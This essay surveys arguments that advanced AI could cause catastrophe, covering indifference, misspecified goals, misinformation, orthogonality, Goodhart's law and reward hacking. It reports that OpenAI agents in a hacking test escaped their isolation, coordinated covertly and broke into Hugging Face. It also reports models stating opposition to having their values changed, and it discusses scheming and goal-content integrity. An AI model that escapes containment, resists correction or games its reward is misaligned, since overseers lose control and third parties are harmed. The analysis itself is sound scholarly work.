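# The main arguments that general AI could cause a catastrophe: indifference to people, unreflective pursuit of goals, and mass misinformation

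## The three arguments and the terms they use

Many researchers and writers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause global harm, up to and including human extinction. Most of them have in mind future systems that would match or outdo people at nearly all intellectual work, though some of the worry concerns tools already on the market. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the debate for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini found views on how likely the harm is ranging from extinction as the default outcome to doubt that the risk is significant. They advised readers to treat the arguments as attempts at plausibility rather than proof.

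Three arguments recur in this debate.

The indifference argument assumes a system that gives human welfare no weight, even if it doesn't dislike anyone. If land, energy or computing hardware would help it achieve its goals, it has a reason to take them and no reason to leave enough for people. If it is capable enough to succeed, people could die or lose control of their future as a side effect.

The argument from unreflective pursuit is that an AI system could pursue a flawed goal with its full ability, without evaluating whether the goal is worth pursuing. The goal could be flawed because people stated it badly or because training produced one that only resembles what they wanted. The more capable the system, the further the result can drift from what its makers intended.

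The mass misinformation argument is that societies could slide into war, lose democratic government or fail to deal with other dangers if enough people come to believe falsehoods or can no longer agree on basic facts. AI makes this more likely because it makes it cheap to produce convincing text, images and conversation, true or false, for millions of people at once.

The arguments about indifference and unreflective pursuit of goals overlap a lot, since a system with a badly stated goal will usually be indifferent to whatever the statement left out. It still helps to separate them because people may doubt them for different reasons. Someone who accepts that machines lack sympathy may doubt that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would misunderstand what its makers meant. It is also possible to accept that machines will misread instructions but doubt that these mistakes would ever lead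 them to compete with people for resources.

### Where the arguments came from

The worry about badly stated goals predates most of the technology. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) considered machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene. He wrote that before starting such a machine, people should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". His gravest example was a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country wants, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

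Two works from 2008 shifted attention to what a capable system would do to pursue almost any goal. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted this. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, gave the indifference argument its best-known wording: the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

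In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned these ideas into two named theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom developed the case at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell traced the problem to the standard practice of giving machines fixed objectives. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set the argument out as six premises and assigned a probability to each.

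The misinformation argument comes from a separate, more recent source, an essay the historian Yuval Noah Harari published in *The Economist* in April 2023. In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, Harari argues that machines with a command of language could reshape the shared stories societies depend on.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) returned to the older argument in its starkest form. They argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that conflict with ours, and that people will lose the conflict. A sympathetic reviewer, in *Book Review*, reads the title as a claim about superintelligence built under roughly present conditions with roughly current techniques, and would still add "probably" before "dies".

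### Definitions

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on a global scale, such as mass death or the lasting loss of human control over the future. The narrower term, existential catastrophe, means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. The distinction matters particularly for the misinformation argument, because it is easier to imagine misinformation leading to terrible outcomes than to permanent ones.

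General AI is a looser term. Here it means a system, or several working together, that performs at least as well as people across most intellectual tasks. Authors disagree about whether "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) refers to what a system can already do or how well it can learn. Carlsmith remarks that it sometimes just means "the big AI thing", and he avoids the term. His threshold is that a system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, political or military strategy, hacking and persuasion. A system could meet this threshold and still be worse than a child at other tasks.

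An agent is a system that acts over many steps to bring about some outcome. Carlsmith's version, agentic planning, requires a system to use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. He thinks the Go-playing program AlphaGo meets this requirement but a thermostat does not. AlphaGo lacks what he calls strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board and so cannot represent the effects of gaining computing power or being switched off.

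A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues because it helps achieve something else, such as saving money to buy a house. In this literature, power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is why it is so often an instrumental goal.

Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users want it to pursue. Not every failure is misalignment. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian because its camera failed, the car malfunctioned but was not pursuing the wrong goal.

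### How reward shapes behaviour

One reason to expect misalignment is how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a central technique in current AI, the developer does not write down how to do a task. The system attempts the task, a reward signal scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematically, training usually increases the expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], over an attempt of T steps. With enough training, the system can become very good at the task. But the algorithm uses only scored behaviour, so it cannot distinguish two systems that have quite different goals but behave the same in training. Bales and colleagues describe two ways for this to go wrong. The reward may favour behaviour that nobody wanted, or the reward may be fine but the system may still acquire a goal that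 produces good behaviour in training and bad behaviour in new situations. They also distinguish using a reward signal from producing a system that has goals, and whether trained systems have goals at all remains disputed.

### The steps the arguments share

Bales and colleagues organise the case about power-seeking AI around why systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy such systems. With small changes the same skeleton fits all three arguments:

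1. AI systems become capable enough.
2. They act in a harmful way, or people use them in one.
3. The harm reaches global scale.
4. Nobody corrects it in time.

The probability of the whole chain is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. Four steps at 90% each multiply to about 66%, and four at 60% each to about 13%, so moderate disagreement about the steps becomes large disagreement about the conclusion. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his six premises this way and got about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. That figure covers only catastrophes caused by misaligned systems that seek power, so it excludes most of what worries Harari.

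The misinformation argument requires less capable AI than the other two. Fluent language, low cost and a large audience might be enough, and Harari was writing about tools of the ChatGPT generation. The other two arguments require systems that could win a contest with people. They might win because they are far more capable than any human, because software is cheap to copy and there are very many of them, or because people hand over control of useful things such as military drones.

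The arguments differ most clearly in whose goals lead to the harmful action. The indifference and unreflective pursuit arguments both depend on the system having goals of its own, so both would be undermined if future AI systems turn out not to have goals in the relevant sense. The misinformation argument would still apply, because a propagandist using an obedient text generator supplies the goal himself. Bales and colleagues set human misuse aside for this reason, as a different kind of risk. But they also list misinformation campaigns among the ways a superintelligent system might gain power. In that case, persuasion is already part of the indifference argument, as a means of gaining power, and treating it as a separate danger would count it twice.

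Correction also fails for different reasons. Carlsmith contrasts a misaligned agent with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people trying to contain it. Competition could also lead companies or governments to deploy an unsafe system, and a system might appear safe during development and become dangerous only afterwards. Misinformation is hard to correct because people have to agree that something is wrong before they can fix it, and misinformation undermines their ability to agree. Harari fears illusions that we might not "even realize" are there.

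### Why consciousness and malice are beside the point

None of these arguments requires AI to have feelings. Bales and colleagues state that the power-seeking argument does not assume consciousness, personhood or humanlike beliefs and desires. It depends on AI being skilled at tasks that help in gaining power. Carlsmith likewise requires only that a system behave enough like a planner for people to predict it as one, which leaves open what, if anything, goes on inside it. Harari sees no sign that AI is conscious, but his argument requires only that people become attached to it. He cites Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who lost his job after claiming in 2022 that a chatbot had become sentient. Harari thinks the claim was probably false, but that Lemoine was attached enough to the chatbot to risk a lucrative job.

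Similarly, none of the three arguments requires the AI to be malicious. The indifference argument requires only that an AI could harm people without having any feelings about them, as a construction crew can destroy an anthill without any feelings about ants. In the argument about unreflective pursuit of goals, the system may be doing exactly what its instructions say. Some people do spread misinformation maliciously, but the malice is theirs, and a false story can still do damage when everyone passing it on believes it.

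### What AI agents can do in late 2026

How far off the capability step is depends partly on how long AI agents can work without help. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates each model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. The figure was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and cautioned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Agents have also acted independently in ways nobody wanted. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had isolated them in a software environment,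 but some found unexpected ways to communicate, coordinated and reached the internet. OpenAI realised only afterwards that its own agents were responsible.

### Kinds of support

Nobody can test the whole chain from capability to catastrophe. Wiener saw this problem when he considered machines that learn to run a "push-button war", because humanity would probably be gone by the time they had enough real experience to learn from. The evidence therefore has to be gathered separately for different steps in the chain. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides Carlsmith's case into separate claims, including that some systems will detect whether they are in training or in use, that some will develop goals that conflict with human ones, and that some of those will seek power.

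Much of the case consists of informal argument, which can show that an outcome is coherent and that a reassuring assumption fails, but is weak evidence of how probable the outcome is. A theorem proves what follows from its assumptions, but with theorems about AI goals, the hard part tends to be establishing whether real AI systems meet those assumptions.

Researchers can use controlled experiments to show how a particular system behaves and, by changing one condition at a time, why. Extending the results to more capable systems, or to situations outside the laboratory, takes further argument. Field observation has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The Hugging Face attack happened to a real company, so nobody can dismiss it as an artefact of an invented scenario, but a single incident is poor evidence about causes or frequency.

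Of these, only expert judgement gives a probability for the whole chain, and the estimates are uncertain. Carlsmith called his 5% estimate "highly-unstable" when he published it in April 2021, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

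## Whether high intelligence brings good goals

A common reply to the arguments about indifference and unreflective pursuit of goals is that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would also realize that it shouldn't. On this view, a superintelligence (a system far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field) would probably have better goals than people do. Those who accept the orthogonality thesis think nobody can count on this.

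### What the thesis claims

In the 2012 paper that named the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom claims that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. On this view, a highly intelligent system could have the goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

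Bostrom thinks the idea that high intelligence need not bring good goals sounds odd because people generalise from other people. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains are almost identical in design, and their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring because it would have evolved, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

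Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent can have plenty of this skill and still fall short of what some philosophers call rationality. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and who therefore prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and planning skill matters most for predicting what a system will do to the world.

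Defined this way, the thesis is hard to deny, but it establishes less than people sometimes assume. It says that a brilliant system with a worthless goal could exist, not that the systems people build will probably be like that. Bostrom argues mainly for the possibility, and he notes in a footnote that a logically possible combination of goal and intelligence may not be easy to build in practice. He leans towards the likelihood claim when he adds that a system caring only about the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare, but he offers little argument for this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a "switcheroo" in which a stronger claim replaces the modest one, making hostile AI seem more probable than the argument warrants. This criticism seems fair, because the possibility claim shows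 that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals but is compatible with almost any probability that things go wrong.

### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known illustration in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), nine years before he named it. In his example, well-meaning programmers build a superintelligence but make a serious mistake in designing its goal system, so its top goal ends up being to manufacture as many paperclips as possible.

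The system is better than people at science, planning and social skills, so it can invent new technology, persuade people to change their behaviour, and block their attempts to interfere. It resists any effort to change its goal. Judged by that goal, it makes no mistake when it starts turning the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. In later retellings, people also end up as paperclips.

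The paperclip story supports only the claim about what is possible. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a system and because the goal carries little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The story can therefore support that claim even if no real company would make this particular mistake, but it is not evidence that a company will make a similar one.

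Even the silly goal of maximising paperclips is harder to state than it looks. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether staples count, or C-clamps, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. If a paperclip must have a reasonable chance of being useful, the maximiser has to leave some paper and some people around, which makes it much less threatening. Programmers could settle only a few of these questions in advance, so Petersen concludes that a system would have to learn any goal of real complexity. He thinks the system could come to ethics through this learning, as discussed below.

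### Why a system might never revise its goal

The maximiser may never decide that paperclips are not worth all this, mainly because of what Bostrom calls goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to stop anyone, including itself, from changing them.

Suppose the agent's goal is U, the number of paperclips, and it considers switching to V, the health of ecosystems. It compares two expected values:

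E[U | keep U] and E[U | switch to V]

The agent compares the two outcomes by their amounts of paperclips, because it has not switched goals yet and still cares about paperclips. An agent that stops caring about paperclips will normally make fewer of them, so the comparison favours keeping U. Healthy ecosystems matter to the agent only if they affect the supply of paperclips. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, uses the same pair of goals to explain why a superintelligence could reflect on its goal and still keep it.

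The same reasoning applies to good goals. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom compares a friendly superintelligence to a true friend, who would not choose to become someone who wants to hurt you. So if a system starts out friendly, people can rely on it not to deliberately abandon its friendliness. He concludes that the choice of the first top goal is extremely important.

An agent sometimes has reason to change its final goals. If others can see its goals, it might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. It might drop part of a goal that is unlikely to matter enough to justify the storage it takes up. It might also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Häggström adds a case in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash a paperclip maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷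 paperclips if the maximiser changes its goal to preserving ecosystems. The maximiser accepts because this means more paperclips. In all of these cases the change serves the goals the agent already has, so the cases give no general reason to expect bad goals to improve.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors pressed Häggström on why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a system that switched goals for that reason never had the simple goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been closer to "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He admits that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent system can have a stable, simple final goal, which is part of the dispute.

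### Conflicting goals and changes of heart

The integrity argument assumes an agent with a definite top goal, as Bostrom said in 2003. He thought it need not apply to people, who have competing drives, desires and ideals and may have no top goal at all.

An agent might want both paperclips and forests but have no settled view of how many paperclips a forest is worth. If it considers giving up one of these goals, each goal gives it a reason to drop the other. Its existing goals do not decide the matter, so the outcome will depend on something else, such as circumstances or further thought about how the two fit together. The argument still implies that the agent will resist changes that are bad for both forests and paperclips, but little beyond that. A fixed exchange rate between the two would give the agent a single combined goal, and the original argument would apply again.

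People also seem to change their values by reflecting on them. Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, who comes to value cheer over money and seems both changed and improved. One could object that Scrooge always wanted happiness and only learned a better way to get it, but Petersen replies that "happiness" is too vague to draw a sharp line between finding the means to it and deciding what one's final goal is. Bostrom discusses people who decide to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, although they may not like children at the time. He suggests that they may already value becoming the kind of person who cares about someone in that way. This would save the integrity argument, but it is hard to test, because it seems possible to invent a hidden prior goal for almost any change of heart.

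Petersen thinks a superintelligence might be more like Scrooge than like the maximiser. If it has to learn its final goal, it has to reason about that goal, and reasoning requires a standard. He proposes coherence, meaning how well possible versions of the goal fit with each other and with the system's beliefs about the world. Petersen himself raises an objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could set out to maximise suffering. He thinks coherence would still lead to ethical behaviour when combined with certain beliefs that any superintelligence would hold. His argument starts from the idea that an agent has to cooperate with its own future selves, but getting from there to caring about other people is a large step.

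The integrity argument fits the language models behind today's chatbots and agents poorly, because their developers do not write a single top goal into them. It is therefore less certain that these models would keep their current values, but we can't infer from this which values they would end up with.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, published in the journal *Ratio*, argue that the standard case for AI risk uses one word in two senses. They reconstruct the case like this:

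1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true when read charitably. But the premise about control is plausible if "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it, while the premise about goals is plausible if it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

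They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If that meaning is general intelligence, the orthogonality premise becomes doubtful. People are generally intelligent and sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revised goals, so a superintelligence should be able to do this too.

If intelligence means instrumental intelligence, the problem lies in the premise about control. Programs such as AlphaGo already play Go far better than any human without endangering anyone. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may see that losing a battle would help win the war. A dangerous system would have to be more like the general. They ask why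 a system that can think this broadly would not also question whether winning at Go matters. They find the usual story arbitrary because its Go program can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but never considers that some things matter more than Go.

Häggström replies that there is a principled place to draw the line. A superintelligence could consider any thought that people can, including that killing all humans has negative utility, without necessarily accepting it. If "utility" means games of Go won, the statement is false whenever the killing makes no difference to the number of wins, so rejecting it would not be stupid. If the statement is about human suffering, the system could agree that it is true but have no reason to care. Realising that it needs electricity helps the system win at Go, whereas deciding that Go is unimportant does not.

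This reply seems to answer the charge of invalidity, because instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises if it covers engineering, politics and persuasion as well as Go. But the reply works best for a system with one settled goal, and Müller and Cannon could fairly object that nobody has shown a broadly intelligent system would have one.

Bales and colleagues give a more down-to-earth answer based on history. Some people have threatened large parts of humanity without going through the transformative self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe. Those people had general intelligence, so it does not reliably protect against dangerous goals. Other people reconsidered and stopped, so we can learn little from these examples about how often an AI system would do the same. But a risk argument requires only that some very powerful system might fail to reflect, or might reflect and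 reach a terrible conclusion.

Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it first appears. They object to presenting this damage as a consequence of superintelligence.

### Would knowing what is right be enough?

Moral realists think there are objective moral facts. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover these facts, as it might discover new physics, and then behave well.

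Häggström points out that this hope requires objective moral truths to exist, sufficiently intelligent agents to be able to find them, and any such agent that knows them to be compelled to act on them. He calls these requirements together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute each one. Someone who gave each requirement a 50% chance, given the ones before it, would give all three together a 12.5% chance.

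The main question is probably whether moral beliefs can motivate action by themselves. David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a system could know that killing people is wrong and have no motive to avoid it. Kant held instead that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Bostrom finds support in Hume but argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Moral beliefs might motivate a system but be outweighed by a stronger desire. A system might also become extremely good at planning without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it, or without some other faculty needed to fully understand morality.

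Even these assumptions together would not guarantee human survival, because survival would also depend on what the moral truth is. Häggström recalls Bostrom's suggestion in *Superintelligence* that if morality consists in maximising pleasure, a perfectly moral system would have strong reasons to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it.

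Häggström doubts that the package is true but thinks it deserves some probability, which lowers the risk without eliminating it. He estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at around 10%.

### From possible goals to likely ones

In a 2015 critique that Bales and colleagues discuss, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel pointed out that safety will depend on the specific goals that future systems develop. Human intentions, technical limits, and training materials and methods will constrain those goals, so they won't be a random selection from all possible goals. The orthogonality thesis could therefore be true but have little bearing on the systems people build. Bales and colleagues recommend that both sides pay more attention to the goals AI systems are likely to pursue, and that anyone who expects those goals to be nearly arbitrary explain why.

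Counting arguments try to explain why training might give an intelligent system bad goals. Many different goals would lead a system to behave well during training, and people would be happy with only a few of them. So, the argument goes, training will probably produce one of the others. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith examined such arguments for systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later.

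In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks cannot work. A network that has learned to sort images into ten categories could label 100 new images in 10¹⁰⁰ ways. All of these are compatible with a perfect record on the training images, but only one is entirely right. If every labelling were equally likely, the network would get 10% of the new images right on average. Networks routinely do far better, because training strongly favours some solutions over others. Counting possibilities is uninformative unless there is a reason to treat them as equally likely.

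Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the ways a network could implement a solution, giving more weight to simpler ones. This method favours solutions that work on new data, as it should, and leaves open whether good goals are simpler than bad ones. Carlsmith preferred a vaguer version of the argument. Since many goals could lead to scheming and nobody knows which ones training favours, he thought the possibility deserved significant weight.

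Belrose and Pope are right that we can learn almost nothing from the raw number of bad goals. But success on new images is weak evidence of good goals, because a system can remain highly competent in new situations while pursuing a goal its makers did not want. Both sides need evidence about which goals training favours.

### Does intelligence need many values?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further than Goertzel and argues that a mind devoted to one fixed goal would not be very intelligent. He bases this on the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out what is relevant from an endless list of possibilities. A paperclip maximiser trying to remove every possible obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, then every remedy for each, then how the remedies interfere with each other. For example, replacing wood with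 metal prevents termite damage but creates a risk of rust. Heylighen argues that no physically possible computer could complete this search.

Animals manage, Heylighen says, because evolution gave them many partial values that rule out most options in advance. An animal spits out a bitter berry without calculating the effect on its survival. These values often conflict, which Heylighen considers an advantage because each keeps the others from going to extremes. He thinks language models acquire something similar from human writing. He puts the probability that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would propose human flesh as a raw material at zero, because its training would steer it away from that suggestion.

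This describes current language models better than the idea of a single-minded maximiser does, and it gives some reason to doubt that a pure maximiser would achieve much. But the frame problem shows only that an intelligent system needs shortcuts, which do not have to be moral values. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned which moves are worth considering, and it uses that knowledge only to win. A dangerous system would also need to remove only the most important obstacles. The historical examples show that having many flexible values has not made people safe either.

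Heylighen's claim of zero probability is too strong, because it rests on an argument rather than a measurement. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had also learned from human writing, and most of the people who wrote it would presumably condemn a break-in.

### Measuring the values of language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out whether language models have coherent values at all. They showed models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving some lives, and asked which they preferred. They asked each question in both orders and then fitted a statistical model to the answers. In this model, the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

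P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as x pulls ahead. A language model whose choices go round in circles, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, will fit the formula badly.

More capable models had fewer circular preferences, and their preferences fitted a utility function better. But this coherence did not make their values good. The researchers found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued human lives differently depending on the country people lived in, which its makers presumably did not intend. More capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed. This resembles goal-content integrity, although objecting to such changes in a questionnaire is much weaker evidence than acting to prevent them.

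If these results hold up, they count against two of the hopeful views above. A single scale predicted many of the models' choices, whereas Heylighen thinks a language model's values cannot be reduced to one utility function. The more coherent models also showed values like these, which they should not have done if coherence led to ethics, as Petersen hopes.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the preferences that language models express stay the same when the format of the question changes. They found a great deal of instability, and small differences in method could change what an evaluation seemed to show. Forced choices are especially worrying because they produce a ranking even when the model has no real preference. Presenting the options in both orders helps, but if a model always picks the first option, averaging the results makes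 it look indifferent when it may only have a habit of choosing whatever comes first.

Another possible explanation for the trend with scale is that more capable models are merely better at sounding like one consistent person, just as they are better at keeping a character's opinions consistent in a story. To distinguish this from real goals, researchers would need to check whether a model's stated preferences also predict what it does as an agent on long tasks, including tasks where acting on those preferences means giving something up.

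## Why a stated goal can miss what people want

King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he starved because "everything" included his food. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, call his wish an incomplete representation of what he wanted. Bales and colleagues point out that stories about golems and genies work the same way. The wish goes wrong because whoever grants it takes it literally and shares none of the speaker's background assumptions.

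In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines someone asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, since cancer kills a person every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read all the biomedical literature and come up with millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because this is the fastest way to test the compounds. The request didn't mention consent or the health of the test subjects, which a human researcher would have taken for granted.

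This is why Russell objects to fixed objectives. The machine treats its objective as everything that matters, so it has no reason to welcome a correction. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can state or measure only part of what they want.
2. A strong optimiser will sacrifice whatever they left out if this gains it even slightly more of what they stated.
3. The stronger the optimiser, the more it can sacrifice, and so the greater the loss.

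The first premise describes misspecification, a stated goal or reward that omits or distorts part of what people want. That premise seems hard to deny. The other two hold only under certain conditions, which a small example can illustrate.

### A worked example

Suppose a factory splits a budget of 100 between output, x, and safety, y. Its true value to people is √x + √y, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The optimiser works with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true value, that counts only x. The last column uses ln x + ln y as the true value instead.

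| Output x | Safety y | √x + √y | ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | no lower limit |

The proxy improves on every line. Moving x from 20 to 50 helps people, so anyone watching the early results would conclude that the proxy works. After 50 the true value falls, and once x passes 80, people are worse off than if they had left the budget alone. With square roots, they lose at most about a quarter of the value they started with. With logarithms, there is no limit to the loss, because no amount of output can make up for having no safety at all.

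This result assumes that output and safety draw on the same budget. If safety had its own protected fund, raising output would do no harm. The result also assumes that the optimiser raises output as far as it can. If it had stopped at 50, it would have done exactly what people wanted.

The third assumption is that the proxy leaves safety out altogether. Undervaluing safety can be nearly harmless. If the proxy were √x + 0.9√y, the optimiser would split the budget about 55 to 45 between output and safety, and the true value would be 14.12 instead of the best possible 14.14. But a proxy of x + 0.9y would still send the whole budget to output, even though it gives safety almost full weight, because it does not reflect people's wish for some of each. So including everything people care about is not enough if the proxy gets the trade-offs badly wrong.

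### Omitted goods in general

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot optimises a proxy that covers only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

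This isn't always a disaster, and they also worked out when it is. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute left out of the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy will then eventually push true utility below any given level, whichever attributes the designer picks and whichever algorithm the robot uses. Diminishing returns, as in the factory example, are one common way to meet the first condition.

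One example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they optimise for revenue and engagement. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. The same happens whichever two of the four they optimise for.

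The theorem describes where optimisation ends up, but not how long people benefit first. A real recommender might keep making its users better off for years, and there is presumably a limit to how much damage it could do. The result is more worrying for a system powerful enough to affect whether people survive, because the lowest possible level of an attribute left out of its goal could then mean that everyone is dead.

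A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something extra. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent with a very valuable terminal goal and an instrumental goal on the way to it. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being at the instrumental goal, the agent may get the highest average reward by staying there forever. Reaching the terminal goal gives a larger reward, but the agent then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state with no reward. Similarly, a person saving for a house might never buy one because they enjoy watching the balance grow.

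### Goodhart's law

People noticed that measures become unreliable under pressure long before worry about superintelligence was widespread. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone tries to use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. It is now usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

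In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind this saying.

Regressional Goodhart happens because the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. Height goes with ability, but the tallest candidates will usually be less good than their height suggests. If the proxy equals the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then

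expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. This is disappointing, but more of the proxy still means more of the goal.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. For example, longer chatbot answers might be better up to a few paragraphs and worse after that. In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the measure on purpose, and with advanced AI that could be the system being trained.

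Whether optimising a measure further is useless or harmful matters a lot to the argument about catastrophe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these cases the weak and the strong Goodhart's law. They proved that which one applies depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between the measure and the goal. If enormous discrepancies are not rare enough, the highest-scoring options tend to be the ones the measure gets most wrong, and choosing them can be counterproductive.

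### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Perhaps careful designers could find a proxy that is incomplete but safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated when this is possible. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. They count a proxy as hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

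J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, some switch that looks like an improvement makes things worse. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

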